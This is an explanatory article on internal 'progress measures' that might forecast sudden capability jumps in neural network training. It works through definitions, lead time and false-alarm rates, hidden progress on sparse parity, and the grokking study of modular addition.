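# Internal progress measures that show neural network capability jumps before behaviour does

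## What a progress measure is and what counts as a warning

A progress measure is a number computed from a neural network's weights, activations or gradients that changes gradually during training while the network's test performance stays flat. Sometimes a network's test score barely moves for thousands of training steps, then climbs most of the way to its maximum over a short stretch. If something inside the network changes throughout the flat period, measuring it might give advance warning of the jump in ability.

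### Training, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given an input, it computes intermediate values, called activations, layer by layer, and the last layer produces an output. Training adjusts the weights in steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One full pass through the data is called an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an epoch takes 20 steps with 1,000 examples in batches of 50.

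Accuracy, the share of answers the network gets right, is a cruder measure than loss. Researchers can measure both on the examples the network trains on or on a separate set it has never seen. Only the unseen set shows whether the network has learned something general or has merely fitted its training examples.

The training program also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network at that step. A checkpoint holds the exact value of every parameter (TensorFlow, *Training checkpoints*), so researchers can return months later and compute any measure of the network at, say, step 5,000. The study of progress measures depends on this, but saved checkpoints also make it easy to analyze the network using knowledge that nobody had when they were saved.

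### What a jump looks like

Loss usually drops quickly at the start of training and then flattens. Google warns that a long flat stretch can give a false sense of convergence, because the loss in deep networks sometimes stays nearly constant for many steps before it falls again. On a plot of test accuracy, a jump appears as a plateau near chance followed by a very steep rise.

Part of the sharpness can come from the way accuracy is scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a small proposition. If an underlying score *s* improves smoothly, and a benchmark reports 1 when *s* has reached a pass mark τ and 0 when it has not, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at τ. A network can raise the probability it gives to the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question and still have an accuracy of zero, if some wrong answer to each question remains slightly more probable.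 Some researchers go further and argue that the choice of metric produces the jumps, a claim that only finer tests of behaviour can settle.

Anyone who wants to measure a warning also has to say when the jump happened, and there is more than one way to do it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) places the start of a breakthrough at the point of greatest acceleration. For a curve *f* and a spacing Δ, it is the step *t* that maximises

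[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

the change just after *t* minus the change just before it. This works on curves of any height, but finding the maximum takes the whole curve, so it can only date a jump afterwards. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, an unreviewed preprint by a single author, uses a fixed line instead: the event is the first time performance crosses an absolute level chosen beforehand. Howe rules out levels set as a fraction of a run's own maximum, because a single freak reading late in training can move them.

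Jumps also appear when performance is plotted against model size instead of training steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes sharp changes in individual tasks on both kinds of plot. Within one training run, each checkpoint develops from the one before, so researchers can follow a quantity in the weights from step to step. Between model sizes, every point is a separate network, usually trained from scratch, so there is no continuous internal history to follow and a forecast has to extrapolate from small networks to larger ones. Most of the evidence on progress measures concerns jumps within a run. That evidence is still relevant to large models, since each has its own training run, but it does not show developers how to predict what a model will be able to do before its run begins.

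A warning would matter because further training can make test results out of date. Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint for a hazardous skill, finds nothing, and continues training. The result was correct for the network's behavioural regime at the time, meaning the range of training over which it behaves in one characteristic way. If the next few thousand steps take the network into another regime, the result no longer applies, and neither does a trend line fitted to the earlier results. Barez and colleagues conclude that tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model where a capability can appear with a little more training. An internal signal that changed early enough would let the developer save checkpoints more often, repeat the tests or stop training.

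### Two founding definitions

The term "progress measure" comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studies networks learning a puzzle whose answer depends on a few hidden bits of the input. The paper defines a progress measure as a single number that is a function of the training algorithm's state, meaning the weights, and is "predictive of the time to successful convergence". If *w*ₜ denotes the weights at step *t* and training succeeds at step *T*, a progress measure is a function *m*(*w*ₜ) whose value helps predict the remaining time, *T* − *t*.

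A year later, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied networks learning to add numbers on a clock face. It credited the idea of hidden progress measures to Barak and colleagues but described them differently, as metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and that vary more smoothly than the transition does.

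The 2022 and 2023 definitions set different requirements. A number that sits at 0, flips to 1 exactly 5,000 steps before every capability jump, and stays there would meet the 2022 definition very well, because the flip shows exactly how many steps remain. It would fail the 2023 definition, because it changes as abruptly as the capability does and may have no causal connection with it. A component that grows slowly and is necessary for the capability would satisfy the 2023 definition, which comes from Nanda and colleagues. But if it were complete 1,000 steps before the jump in one run and 50,000 steps before it in another, it would be nearly useless for predicting when the jump will come. Nanda and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that they have no general way to make that prediction.

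Later writers have tended to conflate smoothness with early warning. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) credits Barak and colleagues with quantities that vary more smoothly than loss or accuracy "and thus" give an earlier signal. Their definition did not include smoothness, and a smoother measure does not always give an earlier signal. For example, a running average of test accuracy over the last 5,000 steps is smoother than accuracy itself but changes later. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) stays closer to the question that matters for a warning, which is whether an observable change appears inside the model before test performance improves.

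A measure can forecast a jump without a causal link to it, just as a barometer can forecast a storm without causing it. But the link matters when conditions change. A number that merely happens to rise before the jump under one learning rate or dataset may not do so under another, while a component the ability depends on is more likely to still appear first. Researchers test for this dependence by ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of the network and checking whether the ability disappears.

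Both definitions assume that the ability will eventually appear, since one refers to "time to success" and the other to "the phase transition". A warning system also has to handle runs in which the ability never appears, which neither definition covers.

### Three questions, with an example in numbers

To count as a warning, a signal must change before behaviour does, be computable at the time without the finished network, and stay below the alarm threshold when the ability never appears.

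In a hypothetical example, a network learns a task with 100 possible answers, so guessing scores 1%. Researchers save a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and compute three internal measures for each. They define the jump as the point when test accuracy first reaches 50%, and they raise an alarm when one of the internal measures first reaches 0.30.

| Step | Test accuracy | Early signal | Concurrent signal | Hindsight measure |
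|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 7,000 | 2% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 9,000 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 11,000 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Lead time is the step of the jump minus the step of the alarm. Here the early signal crosses its threshold at step 5,000 and the jump comes at step 9,000, so the lead time is 4,000 steps. Howe uses this definition, and so does *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful behaviour that develops while a model receives further training. When the alarm comes after the jump, Howe counts the lead time as zero, while the other paper counts it as negative. If an alarm comes 1,000 steps early in one run and 1,000 steps late in another, the average lead time is therefore 500 steps by Howe's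 rule and zero by the other paper's. Howe calls a run with a jump but no alarm a miss.

The lead of 4,000 steps is approximate because it is measured between saved checkpoints. The jump happened somewhere between steps 7,000 and 9,000, and the measure crossed the alarm line somewhere between steps 3,000 and 5,000, so the lead could be between 2,000 and 6,000 steps. When two changes fall between the same two checkpoints, as the changes in accuracy and the concurrent signal do here, their order is unknown.

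A concurrent signal changes at the same time as behaviour, so it gives no warning. Suppose ten runs jump at ten different steps, and the signal crosses its threshold at each jump. The signal then ranks the runs perfectly from earliest to latest, and a paper that reported only the correlation could present it as an excellent predictor. Howe calls this a nowcast and requires every forecast to come with two figures, how well it ranks the runs and how much lead time it gives.

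The hindsight measure has the longest apparent lead in the table, 6,000 steps. Suppose it is the network's score when researchers keep only the components on which the finished network relies. Researchers can't calculate this score at step 3,000, because they can't identify those components until the network is finished. The resulting curve may explain very well how the ability formed, but nobody could have used it as a warning at that step. Barez and colleagues write that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier saved checkpoints, and that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective for this reason.

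Measures differ, though, in how much they depend on hindsight. Researchers can study one finished network and then watch for its mechanism in the next run as it happens, but only if every network trained on the task builds the same mechanism. Hindsight can also influence choices outside the formula. A researcher who tries 200 internal numbers on a finished run will find some that moved before the jump by luck, and one who sets the alarm threshold after seeing the curves will put it where the measure looks best. Howe's remedy is to choose thresholds on one set of runs, freeze every constant, and then score fresh runs once.

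An alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time and no value. Lead time alone cannot reveal this problem, because it is defined only for runs with a jump. Detecting it requires a set of negative runs, in which the ability does not or cannot form. An alarm in a negative run is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs that set one off. If the early signal in the table reached 0.30 in 2 out of 20 negative runs, its false-alarm rate would be 10%. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.15 would move the alarm up to step 3,000 and increase the lead time to 6,000 steps, but it would most likely cause more false alarms, so a lead time means little without the false-alarm rate.

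Howe distinguishes negative runs that stopped too soon from those in which the network settled into the wrong structure and those built so that the ability cannot form, for instance by leaving out the data it needs. An alarm is clearly false if the ability could never have formed, but if the run stopped too soon, the alarm may have been correct, since the ability might have appeared with more training.

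The number of negative runs matters as much as their kind. Five negative runs without an alarm are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a signal with a rate of 45% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. Even when the rate is known and modest, most alarms can be false if the ability is rare. Suppose that 50 runs in 1,000 acquire some dangerous skill, and that a signal detects all 50 with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It will also go off in 95 of the other 950 runs, so only about one alarm in three will be real.

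## Sparse parity, where hidden progress can be proved

Sparse parity, which Barak and colleagues studied, is simple enough that one can prove, as well as observe, that a network improves while its test score stays flat. An input is a row of *n* bits, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. The experimenter secretly picks *k* positions, and an input's label is the product of its bits at those positions. If the positions are 2, 5 and 7, an input with +1, −1 and −1 there has the label +1. The network sees only inputs and their labels, and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

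A guess with some of the positions right predicts the label no better than a guess with none right. Suppose the correct positions are 2, 5 and 7, and a learner guesses 2, 5 and 8. Multiplying its prediction by the label gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. Bits 2 and 5 occur in both products, and any bit times itself is 1, so the result is bit 7 times bit 8, which is +1 exactly half the time. The guess is therefore 50% accurate, even though two of its three positions are right. With *n* = 30 and *k* = 3, there are 4,060 possible sets of positions, and all 4,059 wrong ones have this same accuracy.

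In principle, a number of examples proportional to *k* log *n* is enough to identify the right set, and when the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination (the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations) finds it quickly. Gradient training instead works from averages over batches of examples. A classical result in learning theory shows that any method restricted to noisy averages needs on the order of *n*ᵏ averages at a fixed noise level, which is hardly better than trying every set.

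### Training runs that do not look like luck

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks solve the puzzle anyway, in a number of steps not far from that limit. They trained 15 network designs, including two-layer networks of various widths, single neurons with unusual response curves, and a design that multiplies *k* weighted sums together. They tried each design with *n* = 10, 20 or 30, *k* = 2, 3 or 4, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three ways of drawing the starting weights and three loss functions. Every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts, for at least one of four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight change). Five in 25 is a lenient threshold, but training became very reliable with large enough batches. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, also learned the task but needed batches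 of at least 16.

In almost all of these runs, the error plateaued for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Each step used new examples, so the plateau can't be a period of memorising a fixed training set.

Several observations count against the idea that training wanders at random until it happens on the answer. If it did, no internal measure could give a warning, because a random search that has failed for 10,000 steps is no closer to success than it was at the start. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, whereas a blind search through the weights would take a time exponential in *n*. In a million trials, no run finished far ahead of the rest, but a million random searches among 4,060 candidate sets would include about 250 that were right on the first guess. Making the network wider also did not give the speed-up that would come from running many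 searches in parallel.

In the experiment most relevant to forecasting, the researchers started several runs from the same weights but gave them different random examples. These runs converged at similar times, while runs from different starting weights converged at widely varying times. So the starting weights largely determine when the jump happens, and in principle much of the information needed to predict it exists before training starts.

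The plateau also depends on the network and how it is trained. In wide enough networks whose neurons raise their input to the power *k*, trained with large enough batches, the error fell steadily from the beginning, so the progress was visible in the ordinary test score.

### The Fourier gap

If training isn't searching at random, something must tell it which weights to change. Barak and colleagues located this signal in the gradient at the first step. Take one neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU neuron). Set all its weights to 1, and let the loss be minus the label times the output. The gradient for weight *i* is then

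−average of [ *y* · *x*ᵢ · (1 if *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ is positive, else 0) ],

where *y* is the label and *x*ᵢ is bit *i*. The last factor is a majority vote: it is 1 when more bits are +1 than −1.

If position *i* is one of the hidden ones, *x*ᵢ already occurs in the label *y*, so it cancels in *y* · *x*ᵢ and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. Otherwise, *y* · *x*ᵢ is a product of *k* + 1 bits. The gradient for position *i* measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with that product.

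These correlations differ in size. With *k* = 2, the hidden positions get the correlation between the majority and a single bit, which exists because each bit tilts the majority slightly towards its own value. The other positions get the correlation between the majority and a product of three bits, which is much weaker. In general, for even *k*, the correlation for the hidden positions is (*n* − *k*)/(*k* − 1) times as large as the one for the other positions. Mathematicians call such correlations Fourier coefficients, and Barak and colleagues call the difference in their sizes a Fourier gap.

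For *n* = 31 and *k* = 4, the formulas give a gradient of about 0.0025 at the hidden positions and 0.0003 at the others. The first is about eight times the second, but the gap between them is only about 0.002. Each gradient entry is an average over examples, and each example contributes +1, −1 or 0, so it takes roughly 100,000 examples to reduce the random error to the size of the gap. The gap shrinks as *n* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as *n* to the power *k* − 1. If every gradient entry is estimated to within half the gap, the *k* largest entries are exactly those at the hidden positions.

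From this they proved that a two-layer network learns the puzzle. But the proof uses batches of about *n*ᵏ examples, which are large enough for the hidden positions to stand out after a single step. The rest of the training only adjusts the output layer. The theorem shows that the signal is there from the start, but it doesn't describe a slow build-up over thousands of small batches, which a progress measure would have to track.

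### Measuring the movement of the weights

For small batches Barak and colleagues offer a sketch instead of a proof. Each weight takes a random walk, pushed about by the noise in its batches, and the weights at hidden positions also have a steady drift. After *t* steps the drift has moved a weight by an amount proportional to *t*, while noise has typically moved it by an amount proportional to √*t*, so the drift eventually wins. In the example above, with batches of 32, that would take about 3,000 steps. Their progress measure follows from this picture. It is the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value:

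ρ = maximum over *i* of | *w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(0) |.

In their plots, ρ climbs during the plateau. The loss begins to fall only once the weights at the hidden positions have grown larger than all the others.

This measure is useful as a warning because anyone can compute it without knowing the answer, using only the current weights and a saved copy of the starting ones. A plot of the weights at the hidden positions shows the progress more clearly, but only someone who knows those positions can draw it, so it is useful only in hindsight. The Fourier gap has the same limitation. The researchers also tracked it during training and found that it widened in some runs, which their theory does not explain.

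The evidence on false alarms is thinner. Barak and colleagues compared ρ in successful training with ρ in training on pure noise, which serves as a negative case because there is nothing to learn. The curves were clearly different, but they set no alarm threshold and reported neither lead times nor a false-alarm rate. A fixed threshold would work poorly because, on pure noise, the largest movement keeps growing as √*t* and will eventually cross it. An alarm would have to respond to the shape of the curve instead. Barak and colleagues also note that their definition of a progress measure is easy to satisfy, since the step count would qualify for a program that tries every set in a fixed order.

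### A network whose jump can be calculated

Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network whose whole course of training can be followed exactly. It divides the input into *k* blocks of *n*′ bits, with one relevant position hidden in each, computes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the *k* sums. They assumed very small steps and unlimited data, in the limit where training involves no randomness. The weights at the irrelevant positions then never change, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other *k* − 1 relevant weights. Growth is therefore slow while all the relevant weights are small, and speeds up as they grow.

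Their Theorem 6 turns this into a statement about the plateau. Let *T*(ε) be the first time at which the error is no higher than ε. For *k* of at least 3,

*T*(0.49) / *T*(0) ≥ 1 − O( *n*′ to the power 1 − *k*/2 ).

As the blocks get longer, the right-hand side approaches 1, so the network's error is above 49% for nearly all of training, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A small case shows what an observer would see. The following numbers are a calculation from these equations, and Barak and colleagues do not report them. Take *k* = 3 and blocks of 100 bits, with every weight starting at 1. The three relevant weights stay equal, so each one obeys d*w*/d*t* = *w*², and the solution is

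*w* = 1/(1 − *t*),

which goes to infinity at *t* = 1. (The loss in this model rewards ever larger outputs, so nothing stops the growth.)

In each block, the relevant bit contributes +*w* or −*w* to the sum, and the 99 other bits contribute a random total that is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √99, or about 9.95. Let *q* be the probability that this random total is smaller than *w* in absolute value, so that the relevant bit determines the sign of the sum. Otherwise, the sign is equally likely to be right or wrong. The network is correct when the product of the three blocks' signs is correct, so its error is ½ − ½*q*³.

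| Time *t* | Relevant weight *w* | 1/*w* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.4997 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.498 |
| 0.71 | 3.4 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Halfway to convergence, the relevant weights have doubled, but the error has fallen by less than 0.002 because it depends on *q*³, which is only 0.004 when *q* is about 0.16. Nobody would notice this change on a test set of 8,192 examples, the size used in the experiments, because chance shifts the measured error by about 0.0055. The normal approximation smooths the curve a little, since a sum of 99 signs is always an odd whole number and the exact error falls in small steps. The calculated error stays above 0.49 for 71% of the time to convergence with blocks of 100 bits, and for 97% with blocks of 10,000 bits.

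### Why a gradual measure needs a known law

In this network the irrelevant weights do not change, so the largest weight movement is *w* − 1, and an observer can work out *w* at any time without knowing the hidden positions. Suppose the observer measures *w* = 1 at *t* = 0 and *w* = 2 at *t* = 0.5, and wants to predict when *w* will reach 10, by which time the error has dropped to 0.34. The correct answer is *t* = 0.9.

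Someone who knows the growth law will plot 1/*w* instead of *w*, because 1/*w* = 1 − *t* is a straight line. It falls from 1 to 0.5 over the two readings, and extending it correctly gives 0.1 at *t* = 0.9. Someone who draws a straight line through the two values of *w* will forecast that *w* reaches 10 at *t* = 4.5. Using the growth rate at *t* = 0.5, which is 4 per unit of time, only moves the forecast to *t* = 2.5, still long after the jump.

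Other laws fit the same two readings equally well:

| Assumed law | What moves in a straight line | Forecast for *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | *w* | 4.5 |
| Exponential growth (the law for *k* = 2) | log *w* | 1.66 |
| d*w*/d*t* proportional to *w*² (*k* = 3) | 1/*w* | 0.90 |
| d*w*/d*t* proportional to *w*³ (*k* = 4) | 1/*w*² | 0.66 |

In all four rows, the internal measure is perfectly accurate, changes smoothly and moves long before behaviour does. Yet the forecasts differ by a factor of nearly seven, and one is too early. The difference comes entirely from the law, which here depends on *k*, a property of the task that the observer may not know.

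More readings can show which law holds, but taking them uses up lead time. At *t* = 0.71, *w* is actually 3.4, while exponential growth predicts 2.7 and constant growth predicts 2.4, so a third reading there would rule out both. By then, only 0.19 of the original 0.9 of lead time remains. A gradual measure with an unknown law can still show that something is changing, which may be reason enough to save more checkpoints, but it can't be used to predict when the jump will come.

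### How far the theory extends

The two-layer theorem of Barak and colleagues assumes starting weights of +1 or −1 and an even *k*, as well as the huge batches. Their experiments succeeded under much looser conditions, and later theory has partly narrowed the gap. Kou, Gu and colleagues proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) that a two-layer network can learn the puzzle from about *n* to the power *k* − 1 examples if each update uses only the sign of the gradient. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds directly on the Fourier gap. If each neuron receives a pool of *s* inputs instead of all *n*, the signal grows to about *s* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2, so a coarser estimate of the gradient is enough to find it. This requires more neurons, because some pool has to contain the right combination of hidden positions.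 For *k* = 3, pools a quarter the size of the input make the signal about 4 times stronger and require about 16 times as many neurons.

Starting weights matter a great deal when *k* is large. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies labels that depend on nearly all the bits. A two-layer network can reach perfect accuracy on these if its starting weights are random signs, but gradient descent of limited precision provably fails if they are drawn from a normal distribution. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explain why in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. A neuron with all-ones or random-sign weights computes a plain majority vote, whose Fourier coefficients shrink fairly slowly as the number of hidden bits rises. With normally distributed weights, the vote is weighted and its coefficients are almost always exponentially small. The gradient then carries almost no information,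 and training with a little added noise amounts to a random walk.

So hidden progress is not guaranteed even in this family of tasks. In the cases that Shoshani and Shamir cover, the network is stuck, and its flat test score accurately reflects its lack of internal progress. Their theorem applies only to large *k*, so it doesn't contradict the experiments with 2 to 4 hidden bits. For a network with 100 neurons, 1,000 input bits and starting weights of standard size, it requires more than 900 hidden bits. For small *k*, Barak and colleagues computed the gap numerically with normally distributed weights and 15 input bits, and found that it was often comparable to the gap for a plain majority.

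The timing of the jump depends on how the network is trained, even where the signal exists. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) alters the gradient before each update of the hidden layer, and the jump on sparse parity then typically comes after only a few epochs. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) changes the data instead. It proves, for a single neuron and two hidden bits, that training first on a small fixed set of examples and then on the full distribution speeds up convergence, and that a smaller first set helps more. A developer who had worked out the growth law for one training recipe would have to work it out again after changing the optimiser or the order of the data.

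Real networks also learn many things at once. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that has to learn many separate features, using normally distributed inputs instead of bits. It proves that each feature has its own sharp transition time, which depends on the feature's strength and on how closely the best-aligned neuron matches it at the start. In the simplest case the paper allows, halving that initial alignment makes the wait four times as long, as a law of the form d*w*/d*t* proportional to *w*³ would. The alignment stays close to zero until just before the transition. An observer could in theory forecast each transition time from the starting weights, but would first have to know which direction in the input each feature corresponds to.

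Ren and colleagues show that when the strengths of the features fall off as a power law, the many sharp drops add up to a smooth total loss curve, like those developers see in large models. An individual ability can therefore be about to jump even when the total loss is falling smoothly.

It is less clear how much of this holds in large, realistic networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) discusses a family of solvable models in which learning stalls at a series of flat regions of the loss, and concludes that they apply most directly to early training and to simple settings. In larger networks, the clean jumps of single neurons mix with noise and with the collective behaviour of many neurons. The paper gives the example of modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues studied. When many neurons contribute, the sudden improvement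 is better described as a phase transition of the whole system than as a few weights growing by a simple law.

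## Grokking, where the learned algorithm was reverse-engineered

In the sparse parity experiments, the networks trained on new examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise. Grokking happens when a network trains repeatedly on the same small set of examples. It fits those examples early, fails on unseen ones for a long time, and then starts to get them right, often suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using small datasets that a program generates from a rule. In some of their runs, accuracy on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect long after the network had overfitted its training set. Smaller training sets needed longer training. Anyone watching only training and test accuracy would have had good reason to stop early, because training accuracy could rise no further and test accuracy wasn't moving.

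### The task and the network

Nanda and colleagues chose a task small enough that they could reverse-engineer the trained network. The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct output is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 neurons. Each batch contained the whole training set, so each of the 40,000 epochs was one training step.

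Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay with a strength of 1, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Weights therefore stay large only if they keep reducing the loss, and between two solutions that fit the training set equally well, training eventually settles on the one with smaller weights.

Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

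### Addition by rotation

The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Adding the angles gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. This is correct because 8 + 7 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

The network can't add angles directly, because it stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. It relies on two school identities instead:

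cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

With *A* = 240° and *B* = 210°, the cosine of *A* + *B* is (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0, and the sine is (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1, which gives the point at 90°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

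A lead of 0.13 over the neighbours is small, and the network widens it by using several circles with different spacings. On a second clock where each hour spans 150°, the sum again lands on the position of 3, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

In the network that adds modulo 113, the spacing depends on a frequency *k*, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, and a candidate answer *c* for the sum of *a* and *b* gets a score made up of terms of the form

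cos( *w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*) ).

The main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

To test whether the network computes with the wave patterns in its weights, the researchers removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

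### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures. For every pair of inputs, the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The logits for one answer over all pairs form a 113 × 113 grid of numbers, and a Fourier transform rewrites any such grid exactly as a sum of waves. The sum has three parts:

logits = constant + *K* + *R*,

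where *K* holds the 20 waves that belong to the five key frequencies (four products of sines and cosines for each), and *R* holds all the others.

Restricted loss is computed from the constant and *K* alone. It shows how well the network would do if it used only the rotation algorithm. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples from the constant and *R*. It shows how well the network would do on those examples if it couldn't use the algorithm. A memorised solution should spread over all the waves, so removing 20 of them should barely damage it.

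A hypothetical example shows how excluded loss can rise while training loss stays the same. Suppose the correct answer to a training pair leads every other answer by 12 points, with 2 from *K* and 10 from *R*. Without *K* it still leads by 10, so the excluded loss on this pair is only 0.005. Thousands of steps later, 11 of the 12 points come from *K* and 1 from *R*. The training loss is unchanged because the total lead is still 12, but the excluded loss is now 3.7.

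### The jump comes after the circuit has formed

Plotted over the main run, the two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

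Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup phase, when the rotation circuit already exists. During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the rotation algorithm on its training examples, but neither training loss nor test loss shows the change. On unseen pairs, the memorised part adds only noise, which spoils the answers for a long time. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies made intermediate checkpoints more accurate, so networks that were still failing the test already had part of the ability. Once the circuit is complete, it uses smaller weights to do everything the memorised solution did, and weight decay removes the memorised part.

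Excluded loss looks like a good early signal because it rises steadily for thousands of epochs before the test loss moves. Restricted loss also begins to fall before the test loss does, but it is less smooth, and its curve bends when grokking begins.

Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm and went through the same phases. Two-layer networks did too, although their training was less stable. Networks trained on 60% or more of all pairs generalised at once, without grokking, while those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

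### The hindsight objection

Both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by applying a Fourier transform to the output weights of the finished network. Both can therefore be calculated only after training. Frequencies from an earlier run would not help, because they change with the starting weights. The main run used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, while another run with identical settings used 40, 44 and 53.

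The curves also don't show when the jump will come, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. In all five runs with the main settings, memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400, but the jump came at a different time in each.

A defender of these measures can answer that they depend less on hindsight than they appear to. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the rotation algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised. After analysing the first network, an observer therefore knows what kind of structure to expect in the others and lacks only the frequencies. A footnote in the paper suggests a way to avoid needing them, which is to compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the maximum. This requires nothing from the finished network, so researchers could compute it during training. Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting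 curves were broadly similar but don't include the plots. They set no alarm threshold, so the lead time of this version is unknown.

In a run without weight decay, the network never generalised and the excluded loss did not rise. This is encouraging, because a good progress measure should not signal a jump that never happens. But the paper plots only one such run, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

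He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that an observer can come close to predicting the frequencies before training in a simpler network, with two layers and no attention, that adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron starts as a mixture of all the frequencies, and one becomes dominant during training. This is the frequency with the largest initial size and the best initial match between the phases of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights (the phase is the wave's position along the circle). Both can be measured before the first training step.

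The proof covers only networks with very small starting weights and neurons that square their input. It identifies the winning frequency within a single neuron, not a short list of key frequencies for the whole network. No such short list existed in the network they trained, because its 512 neurons together used all 11 possible frequencies. The analysis also concerns training on every pair, which leaves no unseen examples and therefore no grokking. It might help an observer choose which waves to watch, but it doesn't predict when grokking will happen.

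Another measure is how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever they are. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate. It rose slowly during memorisation and circuit formation and sharply only during cleanup, so most of the rise coincided with the capability jump instead of preceding it.

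The Gini coefficient would also have missed some networks that generalised. Nanda and colleagues trained several networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Six of these reached at least 99.6% test accuracy, but the Gini coefficients of their input weights were only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks that generalised with weight decay. A threshold of 0.5, based on the weight-decay runs, would have missed all six.

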